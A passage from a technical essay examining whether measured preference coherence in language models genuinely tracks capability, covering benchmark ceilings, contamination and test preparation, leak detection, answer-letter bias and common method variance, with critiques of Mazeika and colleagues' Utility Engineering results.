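Even that overstates the precision, because the trios share pairs. A model might rank all ten questions in a group consistently, except that it once picks its least favourite over its favourite. That one answer forms a cycle with each of the other eight questions. If the model's choices were otherwise free of cycles, this would raise its measured cycle probability from zero to 0.33%. Differences among very coherent models can therefore depend on a few answers.

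If strong models score near the limit on both axes, they bunch together in one corner of the plot. The correlation across all models can still be high, but it mostly reflects the difference between weak and strong models. Researchers can better separate the strong models on coherence by adding options that are close in value or by testing more trios of options, though close options also produce the noisiest answers.

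### Log and logit scales

Both Mazeika and colleagues and Wang and colleagues plot the logarithm of cycle probability. On this scale, a fall from 10% to 1% covers the same distance as a fall from 1% to 0.1%. A linear scale would squeeze the second fall into a tenth of the space. For accuracy, which has limits at both ends, the usual choice is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer:

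$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The logit stretches both ends of the scale, so going from 90% to 92% counts about three times as much as going from 50% to 52%.

Such scales can straighten a curve, which makes Pearson's correlation and a fitted line more meaningful. But the ordinary logit assumes a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%, so in the seven-model example the last step is still only about a sixth as long as the first. Rescaling each score to its position between 25% and 93% before taking the logit makes all the steps equal, but this works because we know the invented test's limits exactly. For the real MMLU, a step from 90% to 92% is about 1.7 times as long with a ceiling of 93.5% as with one of 95.1%, and we can't tell from the audit which ceiling is closer to the true one.

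Changing the scale adds no information to the scores. Two models with the same MMLU accuracy remain tied, and Spearman's correlation stays the same. The logit also stretches errors along with real differences. An error of 1.5 points is worth about 0.06 on the ordinary logit scale at 60% accuracy and about 0.20 at 92%. For cycle probability, a further problem is that zero has no logarithm. Researchers who observe no cycles must either leave the model out, which removes the most coherent models, or substitute a small number, in which case the position of the point depends on the number they pick.

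### Harder tests

The most obvious remedy is a harder test. MMLU-Pro is a revised version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, and GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Agarwal and Jain did not rerun the tests but list the best score that developers had reported by August 2026 in each of three groups: frontier models, models of moderate size from around the world, and Indian models. The last row is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions for which the models could use tools.

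| Test | Best frontier model | Best moderate-sized model | Best Indian model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | not reported | not reported | 90.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 91.6% | not reported | 81.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 94.1% | 87.2% | 78.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64.7% | 46.0% | 11.2% |

MMLU's two successors, MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, still separate the groups. Sarvam-105B scores 90.6% on MMLU, close to the ceiling, but is about 10 points behind Claude Opus 5 on MMLU-Pro and about 15 behind GPT-5.6 Sol on GPQA Diamond. Either benchmark would be a better axis than MMLU for a sample that includes models in this range.

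The leading models, though, are nearing the ceiling on the newer benchmarks too. Claude Opus 5 can gain at most 8.4 points on MMLU-Pro, and probably fewer, since Gema and colleagues note that errors from the original MMLU persist in it. GPQA Diamond leaves even less room and, unlike MMLU, has too few questions to separate models with similar scores. A score of 94.1% on its 198 questions has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so a three-point gap between two models, or about six questions, could easily be chance.

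Newer tests can saturate quickly too. Akhtar and colleagues find high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks they studied, including 43% of those less than two years old and 55% of those more than five years old. Keeping questions private made no clear difference, although only four of the benchmarks had private questions. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated.

Humanity's Last Exam leaves the most room at the top, but Sarvam-105B's score of 11.2% suggests that weaker models would score near the floor. A sample running from Llama 2 7B to Claude Opus 5 would need questions of widely different difficulty, because the strong models would have similar scores on MMLU and the weak ones would have similar scores on Humanity's Last Exam.

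## Contamination and test preparation

A benchmark score can mislead even when the test is hard enough, because a model may have been trained for it. Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Test preparation is training on material of the same kind and format as the benchmark, but not on the questions themselves. Either can give a model a higher score than an equally capable one, which places it further to the right on a capability axis.

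Most researchers regard contamination as a fault, but test preparation is ordinary practice. Some developers mix instructions and answers into pretraining, the main phase in which a model learns to predict text. Others choose training texts by checking which ones improve benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes an automated way to select texts. A small classifier learns which documents resemble benchmark examples, and by default the researchers keep only the closest 10% of the text.

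### The advantage of newer models

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) measured how much test preparation affects comparisons between models. The researchers tested 56 base models (not yet trained as chat assistants), with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. They included only models with a known amount of training text, which they needed to estimate training compute.

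They divided the models at November 2023, because technical reports from about that time begin to mention practices that may amount to test preparation. Qwen 1.5 and OLMo 1.7, for example, had instruction data in their pretraining, and Meta chose the data mixture for Llama 3 partly by benchmark results. Moving the dividing line by a few months made little difference. The researchers then fitted this equation to the scores:

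$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c) + \theta N + r$$

A is a model's accuracy, C is its training compute, and r is the accuracy of guessing. Accuracy stays at r until log C reaches a threshold c, then rises with slope α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal compute. θ was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

Such an advantage could mean that developers had learned to get more knowledge and reasoning out of the same compute. To find out, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave all 56 models the same practice through fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small set of data, and then tested them again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 maths examples for GSM8K.

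After this practice, the gap between newer and older models was about half a point on each test and was not statistically significant. Older models gained far more, often rising more than 10 points from chance. Newer models gained little, as expected if they had already had similar practice during pretraining.

The fine-tuning settings might have suited the older models better, so the researchers gave each newer model the best of five learning rates on MMLU and left the older ones on their original settings. The newer models went from half a point behind to half a point ahead, but the difference was still not significant.

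They also reproduced the gap artificially. Using only older models, they fine-tuned a copy of each of the larger ones. The copies led the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' actual lead. When they then fine-tuned both groups, the lead shrank to about 0.6 points. This kind of training can therefore produce the whole gap, but the experiment can't show how much such training any particular developer gave a model.

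### Practice with the format

A newer model might also do well on MMLU because it has memorised the questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this explanation by keeping the questions and changing the format of the tests. ARC Challenge, a school science test, and HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, normally use a "cloze" format, in which the model never sees a list of options and its answer is the option it gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. The researchers rewrote both tests with lettered options, as in MMLU, and ran MMLU in the cloze format. The table shows the gap between newer and older models at equal compute.

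| Test and format | Gap before equal practice | Gap after equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge, cloze | 0.1 points | not tested |
| ARC Challenge, lettered options | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag, cloze | 1.2 points | not tested |
| HellaSwag, lettered options | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |
| MMLU, cloze | 0.8 points | not tested |
| MMLU, lettered options | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |

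Newer models clearly outscore older ones wherever the options have letters and the models have not had equal practice. Gaps below two points are not statistically significant. Memorising the questions would probably help in both formats, so it is unlikely to explain most of the lead. It could still explain the lead on MMLU, since a model that memorised a question with its lettered options might recall the answer only in that layout.

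The practice material for MMLU is also unlikely to add knowledge. Wang and Heckel (2026) point out in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* that it consists largely of reading-comprehension exercises, which teach few of the facts that MMLU asks about. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) provides separate evidence that knowing a fact and picking it from a list are different skills. During training, the ability to complete a sentence with the right fact appeared after 70,000 steps, and the ability to answer multiple-choice questions appeared after 99,000.

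An MMLU score mixes knowledge with skill at multiple-choice tests, which affects the low end of the capability axis most. Among the older models, MMLU accuracy begins to rise above guessing at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly the training compute of Pythia 6.9B. After the models practice on 64,000 questions, accuracy begins to rise at about 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, closer to the training compute of Pythia 410M. Weak models therefore score close to chance on MMLU partly because they are unfamiliar with the format, and a researcher can reduce this effect without writing an easier test.

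Preference researchers usually study chat models, which have had more practice at answering questions than base models, but some chat models may still have had more practice than others. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated their experiments on 36 chat and instruction-tuned models and report that the findings carry over well.

### Train-before-test

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, turned equal practice into a general evaluation method. They fine-tuned 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters separately for each of 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models, and ranked the models on each benchmark before and after fine-tuning. The benchmarks did not include MMLU.

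Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Averaged over all pairs of benchmarks, τ was 0.52 on ordinary scores and 0.76 after equal practice. If we ignore ties, two benchmarks agreed on average on about 76% of model pairs before the practice and 88% after it. τ rose for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. The gain was especially large for NQ-Open, a test of factual questions without answer options, whose average τ with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

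This matters for a coherence trend because two benchmarks that order the models differently can give different trends from the same preference data. Equal practice makes the result depend less on which benchmark the researcher chose. It also raises the share of variance in the scores explained by their first principal component from 70% to 86%.

Benchmark rankings could agree merely because some models respond better to fine-tuning and so move up every ranking. To check this, Zhang and colleagues measured how well each of the 61 models predicted text from 2025, which no model could have seen because all had been released earlier. The text came from Wikipedia articles, StackExchange questions and answers, and scientific preprints.

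On ordinary scores, the fresh-text rankings agreed only moderately with the benchmark rankings (an average τ of 0.48). After equal fine-tuning, agreement rose to 0.74. For base models, the fresh-text ranking before fine-tuning agreed even better with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, at 0.78. So the differences that appear after equal fine-tuning mostly existed before it.

For instruction-tuned models, the corresponding figure was only 0.51. Instruction tuning tends to raise benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting ordinary text. Prediction of fresh text is therefore a poor measure of capability for the chat models in preference studies, even though contamination can't affect it.

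### Practice by reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning needs suitable practice material, and the choice of material can affect the results. Wang and Heckel trained one small maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, separately on about 1,000 examples from each of four data sets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the data set. If researchers use equal practice to correct a capability axis, the choice of material adds a large new source of error.

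Their alternative uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. The model first practises on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it the format. It then practises on the benchmark's own questions without the answer key. It answers each question 32 times, and the most common answer counts as correct.

To check whether practising on test questions without the answers amounts to contamination, Wang and Heckel let models practise on half of MATH500 and tested them on both halves. The scores on the two halves were almost the same, so the models had not merely learned the particular questions.

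The method changed model rankings much as fine-tuning does. The rank correlation between GSM8K and another maths test, MathQA, rose from 0.58 to 0.91. The method also removed most of the apparent benefit of extra training in reasoning. Several versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with this extra training led the base model by an average of 27 points in their published scores, but the lead nearly vanished once all the models were given practice.

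A direct score can badly understate a model's ability, as it did with Llama 3.2 3B. The base model's published score on MATH500 was 0.6%, against 50.0% for a version with reasoning training. After practice the scores were 40.5% and 46.3%, so the gap fell from 49.4 points to less than 6. The base model can't have learned to solve 40% of the problems from one solved example and its own guesses, so it must have had most of the skill from the start.

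Models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill series, which were trained on the outputs of a much stronger model, kept their lead even after all the models had been trained for the test. Researchers therefore can't attribute all the gains from post-training to test preparation.

The method rewards a model for agreeing with itself. Wang and Heckel found that, with the second stage alone, one model learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses on a medical diagnosis test. This training could also make a model's preferences steadier, which is a drawback for studies of coherence. A researcher who uses it should therefore measure capability on the practised copy and preferences on the original model.

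### How researchers detect leaked questions

The most direct check for contamination is to search the training data for the test questions. A common rule counts a question as found if any run of 13 words from it appears in the training text, and *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) applies this rule to samples of up to a million documents from each data set. The rule misses paraphrases and can flag a question merely for quoting a well-known passage. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a more thorough comparison that adds a search for near-duplicates and an assessment of meaning. It covers 1,535 training tasks and 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, which include GSM8K but not MMLU.

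Anyone without access to the training data needs indirect evidence of contamination. Ni, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need*, use the fact that four answer options can appear in 24 orders. A model that has never seen a question should assign about the same probability to most of these orders. If a model gives the highest probability to the order in the published test, the researchers flag the question as leaked.

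A controlled experiment tested the method on 1,000 MMLU questions. Llama 2 7B was trained further on 500 of them, and the other 500 were held out. After one pass through the training questions, the method flagged 62% of them as training data. After ten passes, it flagged 97%.

The method also produced many false alarms. Its reported precision after one pass was 76%, which means it also flagged about 98 (20%) of the 500 questions held back. Chance would give 1 in 24, or about 4%. Some questions list their answer options in a natural order, such as numbers from small to large, which any model would give a high probability. Llama 2 may also have seen some MMLU questions before the experiment. Either way, if the method flags 20% of MMLU for some model, this is weak evidence of a leak.

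Detection became much harder when the researchers allowed for the possibility that a developer had shuffled the options. With their best threshold, accuracy was 51% after one pass, barely better than a coin flip, and 80% after ten.

Ni and colleagues applied the method to 35 open models and four benchmarks, and found the most signs of leakage in the Qwen family. This matters for *Utility Engineering*, which includes many Qwen models. But the experiment measured how well the method detects leaked questions and did not estimate how many points they add to a score. The method is also hard to apply to proprietary models such as GPT-4o, because it needs the probability that the model assigns to the question's text, which public interfaces rarely provide.

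If a model would normally answer a share s of the questions correctly and has memorised the answers to a random share f, its score rises by only f(1 − s). With a tenth of MMLU memorised, a model at 50% gains 5 points, one at 70% gains 3, and one at 90% gains 1. The same amount of contamination therefore raises weaker models' scores more than stronger models' scores, which narrows the gap between them.

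### Inflation that hides a trend

Inflated scores weaken a coherence trend if the inflation has nothing to do with coherence. Suppose that real MMLU knowledge varies across models with a standard deviation of 10 points. Contamination and practice add inflation with a standard deviation of 5 points, unrelated to either knowledge or coherence. The slope of coherence on MMLU accuracy is then multiplied by

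$$\frac{10^2}{10^2+5^2} = 0.8$$

The correlation is multiplied by the square root of 0.8, just as with measurement error. But rerunning the test reveals only random error, which changes the score, and not inflation, because a model that has practised for MMLU will do well every time. A benchmark can therefore have a retest reliability close to 1 and still be a poor measure of knowledge.

The loss is much greater among models with similar knowledge. If real knowledge varies by 3 points and inflation still varies by 5, the slope shrinks to about a quarter (9/34) of its true value. A true correlation of 0.80 within such a group would appear as 0.41.

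### Inflation that creates a trend

The opposite error arises when the same training raises both scores. Developers who put more work into post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, may give their models more practice at multiple-choice questions and also make the models' choices steadier. Coherence would then rise with MMLU accuracy even if coherence were unrelated to knowledge.

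Suppose that half the models have had this heavier post-training. It adds g points to their MMLU scores and d standard deviations to their coherence, where one standard deviation is the ordinary spread of coherence among models with the same post-training. Knowledge varies with a standard deviation of σ points and is unrelated to both coherence and post-training. The correlation between MMLU accuracy and coherence is then

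$$r = \frac{gd/4}{\sqrt{(\sigma^2+g^2/4)(1+d^2/4)}}$$

The quarters appear because a variable that is 1 for half the models and 0 for the rest has a variance of one quarter. For example, g could be 7, close to the MMLU advantage that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found for newer models, and d could be 1. If knowledge varies by 10 points, the correlation is then 0.15. If it varies by only 3 points, the correlation is 0.34, because the same 7 points make up much more of the difference between models.

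Neither figure is close to the correlation of 0.756 that Mazeika and colleagues report between MMLU accuracy and utility model fit. Scores spread evenly over their MMLU axis, from 50% to 90%, would have a standard deviation of about 11.5 points. If half the models gained 7 points and nothing else linked scores to coherence, the correlation could not exceed 0.30, even if post-training completely determined coherence. A correlation of 0.756 would require a gain of more than 17 points, and coherence would have to depend almost entirely on post-training.

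Preparation could still account for part of the trend. If post-training had given half of Mazeika and colleagues' models 7 extra MMLU points and one extra standard deviation of coherence, comparing only models with the same post-training would lower the correlation from 0.756 to about 0.73. This two-group calculation is crude, since post-training comes in many degrees and its effect on MMLU scores may vary more than an average gap suggests. But preparation would have to raise scores by much more than 7 points to change the correlation substantially.

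Changes in ranking give another rough check. The preprint of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' study reports that giving models equal practice moved them an average of 4.8 places, and at most 16, in an MMLU ranking of 56 models. On GSM8K, the average was 7.7 places and the maximum 21. If the shifts roughly follow a bell curve, the MMLU rankings before and after practice have a correlation of about 0.93. If the same held for Mazeika and colleagues' models, the formula that limits the trend with model size would put the correlation between coherence and MMLU scores after equal practice between about 0.46 and 0.94. The trend would remain positive, though its strength could change considerably.

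Among ten or twenty leading models whose knowledge differs by only a few points, however, unequal post-training alone could produce a correlation of 0.3. It could also hide a real trend if the models with the most practice at multiple-choice tests were not the most coherent. Without information about test preparation, a weak correlation in such a sample is little evidence for or against a trend.

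Mazeika and colleagues do not recompute their trend on decontaminated or equally prepared scores. For their open models, one could equalize preparation by fine-tuning a copy of each on the same multiple-choice questions, testing the copies on MMLU, and plotting the new scores against the coherence of the originals. Qwen2.5 1.5B is smaller and newer than Llama 2 13B but scores higher on MMLU, so the pair helps separate size from MMLU accuracy as explanations of coherence. Equal practice might reverse their MMLU order, in which case the pair would no longer separate the two explanations.

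A university group with access to a computing cluster could do this work. Fine-tuning all 56 models in the original study took about 10,000 hours on Nvidia H100 processors. Proprietary models are the main obstacle because, as Zhang and colleagues note, some companies do not make it easy to fine-tune them. Scores from equally prepared models also show only whether coherence is correlated with knowledge. Researchers who want to predict a finished model's coherence from its published results still need the ordinary scores, including their inflation.

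## Answer consistency shared by the benchmark and the preference test

Equal practice removes one advantage unrelated to knowledge, but in both MMLU and the preference test, a model still picks from lettered options and the researcher records only the letter. A model that handles letters badly will do worse on both tests, regardless of its knowledge or preferences. Models that differ in this skill can therefore show a coherence trend even when they have the same knowledge and preferences.

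The skill is part of answer consistency, a model's tendency to give the same answer when the option order, the labels or the random sample change. Besides position bias, a model can have a label bias, a tendency to choose a particular letter wherever it appears. In an ordinary prompt A always comes first, so researchers can't tell the two biases apart without changing the labels or their order. A model can also fail to give a letter, by refusing or explaining both sides, for instance. MMLU software usually marks such a reply wrong. In a preference test, the researcher has to drop it, ask again or guess what the model meant.

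### Moving the correct answer

*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested for position and label bias on MMLU by putting every correct answer under the same letter. LLaMA-30B, a Meta model from early 2023, scored about 53% with the original order, 68% with every correct answer at A and 41% with every correct answer at D. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about 67% with the original order and between 61% and 74% when the answers were moved. Moving the correct answer therefore changed whether LLaMA-30B was right on at least 27% of the questions, and whether GPT-3.5 Turbo was right on at least 13%.

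The researchers traced most of the effect to the labels. The models gave some letters extra probability regardless of the options they labeled, and the bias shrank when the researchers removed the letters.

Shuffling the options at random does little to reveal a model's bias toward one letter. MMLU's correct answers fall about equally on the four letters, so a model that often picks A scores much the same before and after a shuffle. The bias shows up when a researcher counts only the questions that a model gets right in several orders. A shuffle can also lower the score of a model that has memorised the published order. In *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024) found that every model they tested lost accuracy under shuffling, some much more than others. Such differences can change the order of models on a capability axis. In *When Benchmarks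 are Targets*, Alzahrani and colleagues (2024) found that small changes, such as a new option order or another way of reading the answer, moved models by up to eight places in an MMLU ranking.

These experiments cover models from 2023 and early 2024. For newer models, the scores limit how large the effect can be. If faulty questions cap MMLU scores at about 95%, each percentage point of random answers lowers the score by at least 0.7 points, because a random answer is right a quarter of the time. A model that scores 92% can therefore be answering at most about 4% of the questions at random. For a model that scores 55%, the limit is 57%, which rules out very little.

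A low rate on MMLU doesn't guarantee a low rate on preference questions, because MMLU questions have right answers and a choice between a kayak and a horse doesn't. Mazeika and colleagues report that order effects become rare in larger models but persist in the strongest ones they tested. On pairs where a model's confidence was below 70%, GPT-4o leaned towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned strongly towards "B".

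### A trend made from random answers

A coherence trend can arise with no change in knowledge or values. In an invented example, every model has learned the answers to 80% of MMLU's questions and has the same strict ranking of outcomes. The models differ only in q, the probability that a model picks a letter at random regardless of the question's content.

On MMLU, a model attends to the question with probability 1 − q and is then right 80% of the time. Otherwise it guesses among four letters and is right a quarter of the time. Its accuracy is

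$$A = 0.8(1-q) + \frac{q}{4} = 0.8 - 0.55q$$

On a preference question, an attentive answer always follows the ranking, and a random one goes against it half the time. Any single comparison is therefore wrong with probability e = q/2. As before, the chance of a circle among three ranked outcomes is the chance that a comparison is wrong times the chance that it is right:

$$P(\text{circle}) = e(1-e) = \frac{q}{2}\left(1-\frac{q}{2}\right)$$

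| Random answers (q) | MMLU accuracy | Wrong comparisons | Cycle probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 58.0% | 20% | 16.0% |
| 10% | 74.5% | 5% | 4.8% |
| 2% | 78.9% | 1% | 1.0% |

Cycle probability falls almost linearly from 16% to 1% as MMLU accuracy rises. The Pearson correlation across the three models is −0.999, or −0.92 using the logarithm of cycle probability. The three models have identical values, though a reader who saw only the plot might conclude that better models have more orderly values.

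The example assumes that a model has the same q on both tests and that its random answers are independent of one another. Most importantly, it assumes that random answers are as common on questions the model could answer as on the rest. If each model guessed only when it didn't know, all of them would score 85% on MMLU (80% known plus a quarter of the remaining 20%). The points would then lie on a vertical line with no trend, however much the models differed on preference questions. So the artefact arises only if models sometimes answer at random on questions they could answer. The LLaMA-30B result offers some evidence of this, because the model lost 12 points when the correct answers moved to D, but some of those points may have been lucky guesses at other letters.

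Always picking the same letter during lapses has much the same effect as choosing at random. On MMLU, a model that answers "A" in every lapse is right in about a quarter of them. If a researcher asks each preference question once, with the outcomes in random order, answering "A" is also equivalent to choosing at random. Replies without a letter lower the MMLU score more than guesses do. A model that knows 80% of the answers and fails to give a letter on 10% of the questions scores 72%, against 74.5% if it guesses on those questions.

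### How the study counts cycles

The formula for cycle probability applies to single answers, but Mazeika and colleagues collect 20 answers per pair. If they take the majority, independent lapses have almost no effect. At q = 40%, each answer agrees with the ranking 80% of the time, but the majority of 20 contradicts it in only about 0.16% of pairs, counting half of the ties as contradictions. The cycle probability falls from 16% to about 0.16%. At q = 10%, it is practically zero.

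Mazeika and colleagues don't make clear which rule they used. In a caption in the preprint, they call the measure the "log probability of cycles in sampled preferences". That could mean that they drew a single preference for each pair according to its win rate, in which case the formula applies, or that they used majorities on the pairs they had asked about. The coin-flip baseline of about 33% doesn't distinguish these readings, because both would give 25% if ties were broken at random.

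The choice of trios adds more uncertainty. Mazeika and colleagues asked about only 8,965 of the 124,750 pairs. If they had chosen those pairs at random, they would have asked about all three pairs in about 7,700 of the 20.7 million possible trios. Their procedure favours outcomes with close scores, so the trios with complete data probably contain more close calls than random trios do. A cycle probability from such trios would overstate how often cycles occur across the whole list.

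Taking the majority answer also doesn't correct lapses that recur on the same pairs, though it does average out random ones. Suppose a model has a letter habit on a share q of the pairs and answers "A" all 20 times on each of them. Each outcome in the pair then wins ten times. If the researcher breaks these ties at random, half of them go against the ranking, and the cycle probability is again (q/2)(1 − q/2).

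Random lapses affect the three basic coherence measures to different degrees. They affect average confidence most, because every stray answer lowers it. In the example, a model with q = 40% would have a confidence of about 80% on a typical pair, even though the majority answer was almost always right. Lapses affect utility model fit less, because Mazeika and colleagues compare the predictions with the option that most of the 20 answers favoured. In their results, the correlation with MMLU accuracy is 0.873 for average confidence and 0.756 for utility model fit. The higher correlation for confidence fits the idea that steadiness in answering contributes to both axes, but it is weak evidence, because the ranges around the two figures overlap widely and confidence may just be the less noisy measure.

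### How much of the trend it could explain

In real samples, models differ in knowledge as well as in q, and the differences in knowledge dilute the artefact. Let knowledge have a standard deviation of σ_K across models, let q have a standard deviation of σ_q, and let the two be unrelated. If average knowledge is 75%, each percentage point of random answers costs about half a point of accuracy (75% minus the 25% from guessing). If coherence depends on q and nothing else, its correlation with MMLU accuracy has a size of about

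$$|r| = \frac{0.5\,\sigma_q}{\sqrt{\sigma_K^2 + (0.5\,\sigma_q)^2}}$$

With σ_K = 10 points and σ_q = 5 points, the correlation is 0.24. Reaching the 0.756 that Mazeika and colleagues report for utility model fit would require a much larger σ_q. If their MMLU scores have a standard deviation of 11.5 points, random answers alone would have to produce a standard deviation of 8.7 points, which would require a σ_q of about 17 points. Rates of random answers spread evenly from 0% to 60% across models would have a standard deviation that large.

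The chat models in *Utility Engineering*, most of them from 2024, probably do not vary this much. Rates spread evenly from 0% to 20% are more plausible for a sample that includes a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and they could produce a correlation of about 0.25. Answer consistency alone is therefore unlikely to have created the whole trend, but it could have made it noticeably steeper, mostly through the weakest models.

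Strong models lapse less often, but they also differ less in other ways. If knowledge and the lapse rate q each vary by only 1.5 points, and each point of q lowers accuracy by nearly 0.7 points, the correlation could reach 0.56. Nobody seems to have measured how often models near MMLU's ceiling answer at random on questions they know. Without that figure, we can't rule out that a modest coherence trend among ten frontier models comes entirely from lapses in choosing answer letters.

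### Does "always A" express indifference?

Mazeika and colleagues agree that order effects exist but deny that these effects make a model's preferences less coherent. In their view, always picking "A" is a learned way of expressing indifference when the question allows no other way. People similarly tick the first box on a form when they don't care.

Their clearest example is a choice between $3,000 and a car. GPT-4o answers "A" in both orders, so it picks whichever option comes first. It picks the money in both orders when the researchers raise the amount to $10,000, and the car in both orders when they lower it to $1,000. So GPT-4o defaults to "A" only when the two options are close in value, and otherwise shows a sensible preference.

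Mazeika and colleagues also fit utility models with and without averaging over the two orders. Across a wide range of language models, the fitted scores predict held-out choices much better after averaging, which they take as strong evidence that order effects represent indifference.

Averaging over both orders does improve the fit, but it would do so whether the bias towards a letter reflects indifference or is simply a defect, because averaging cancels any such bias that is equally strong in both orders. The better fit shows that there is a ranking underneath the bias, but not which explanation of the bias is correct.

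The car example has a similar ambiguity. Suppose a model's choice depends on the strength of its preference for x, written s, plus a pull towards the first option, written b. On the logit scale,

$$\text{logit}\,P(x \text{ listed first}) = s + b, \qquad \text{logit}\,P(x \text{ listed second}) = s - b$$

The model will mostly pick the first option in both orders when its preference is weaker than its tendency to answer "A". GPT-4o might mildly prefer the car to $3,000 and still answer "A" twice. On this account, an order effect means that the preference is too weak to overcome this tendency, and a model with a strong tendency will have many such pairs. Raising the money in small steps from $1,000 to $10,000 would show the range of amounts over which the model answers "A" in both orders. If that range is much wider for weaker models, the tendency contributes to the coherence trend by hiding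 preferences that a stronger model would reveal.

Critics who reran the preprint's code also found order effects on pairs where indifference seems unlikely. When GPT-4o mini had to choose between saving a person from a terminal illness and receiving $30, it chose the money 68% of the time with the person listed first. With the order reversed, it chose to save the person more than 99.9% of the time. Averaging the two orders gives saving the person a win rate of about 66%, which looks like a mild preference. But if the second probability was 99.999%, as in the rerun, the additive model puts s at about 5.4, which means that GPT-4o mini would save the person 99.5% of the time without any bias towards a letter.

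The result is unreliable. With the same prompt, a member of the original team got more than 95% for saving the person, and later reruns ranged from about 40% to 90%. But the calculation doesn't depend on that one case. Averaging win rates over the two orders balances a position bias without removing it, and can make a strong preference look weak. This is a reason to estimate the bias separately, as Wang and colleagues do when they fit scores.

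### Offering a neutral option

A more direct way to look for indifference is to offer the model a neutral option. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Khan and colleagues (2025) added such an option to choices between saving people of different nationalities. GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. Mazeika and colleagues had calculated from the forced version of such choices that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

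The result supports the idea that GPT-4o is indifferent between nationalities, and it casts doubt on the exchange rates. Graham and colleagues suggest that a model without a clear preference still has to name a nation, and that weak cues, such as associations with a country's name, may then determine its choice. A strong model could follow such cues very consistently. It would then have few cycles and fit a utility model well, but its coherence would reflect consistent handling of cues more than values it would endorse.

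The neutral answers could be read in other ways. Developers train models not to rank people by nationality, so GPT-4o may pick the neutral option because it is the acceptable reply. Models may also choose the extra option merely because it is there. And a model can be indifferent between two nationalities while clearly preferring a fall in global poverty to a coffee mug. A useful follow-up would add the neutral option to all 500 outcomes, for weak and strong models alike. Mazeika and colleagues are right about what the letter habit means if models choose "neither" on the position-biased pairs, but wrong about any weak model that chooses a side in the three-option version and still follows the letter in the two-option version.

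### Counting every inconsistency

Some researchers treat any variation in a model's answers as incoherence, whatever its cause. Graham and colleagues say several studies take this approach, including one by Hägele and colleagues (2026) that separates the random part of a model's errors from the systematic part.

This approach has a practical justification. If a model always takes the first option listed, whoever writes the list controls its choices. By changing the order, a trader could get the model to choose the horse over the kayak, the kayak over the mug, and the mug over the horse. To a company that lets the model make purchases, it matters little whether a loss came from a habit of picking the first option or from confused values.

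Indifference, however, has different consequences from a letter habit when money is involved. An agent that doesn't care whether it has the horse or the kayak may swap them freely, but it has no reason to pay for the swap. A small bonus should also be enough to create a preference. If GPT-4o is truly indifferent between $3,000 and a car, it should choose $3,100 over the car in both orders. If it still chooses "A" both times, the letter habit has overridden a preference that the model ought to have.

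Related evidence counts against the most charitable reading. According to Graham and colleagues, Ajayi and colleagues (2026) edited options in controlled ways and found that models at every level of capability often picked one option over another but failed to pick an improved version of it over the same alternative. Indifference can't easily explain these failures, because an improvement should only strengthen the choice. If the failures are as common in strong models as in weak ones, a coherence trend based on the unedited options would also overstate how much more coherent the strong models are.

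The best approach depends on what the trend is for. Someone who wants to predict how steadily a model will choose in practice should count every inconsistency. Someone making claims about a model's values needs a measure that separates a weak preference from a habit of picking a particular answer letter, because that habit is not evidence of which outcomes the model favours.

### Common method variance

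Psychological questionnaires have the same problem. Two questionnaires about unrelated traits can correlate because some people tick "agree" on everything. Psychologists call this common method variance, meaning variation that two measures share because they use the same method. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed detecting it by measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and comparing all the correlations.

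For the coherence trend, the traits are knowledge and preference coherence, and the methods are choosing a letter and answering in words.

| | Coherence from letters | Coherence from words |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge from letters | both tests share the letter format | different formats |
| Knowledge from words | different formats | both tests share the written format |

If the letter format inflates the trend, the correlation in the top-left cell will be higher than the two correlations between different formats. The gap depends on how much letter handling contributes to each score. Suppose letter handling explains a quarter of the variance in both MMLU accuracy and utility model fit, and is unrelated to everything else that affects them. Its correlation with each score is then 0.5, and it adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the correlation between them. An observed correlation of 0.756 would fall to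 about 0.51 between measures in different formats.

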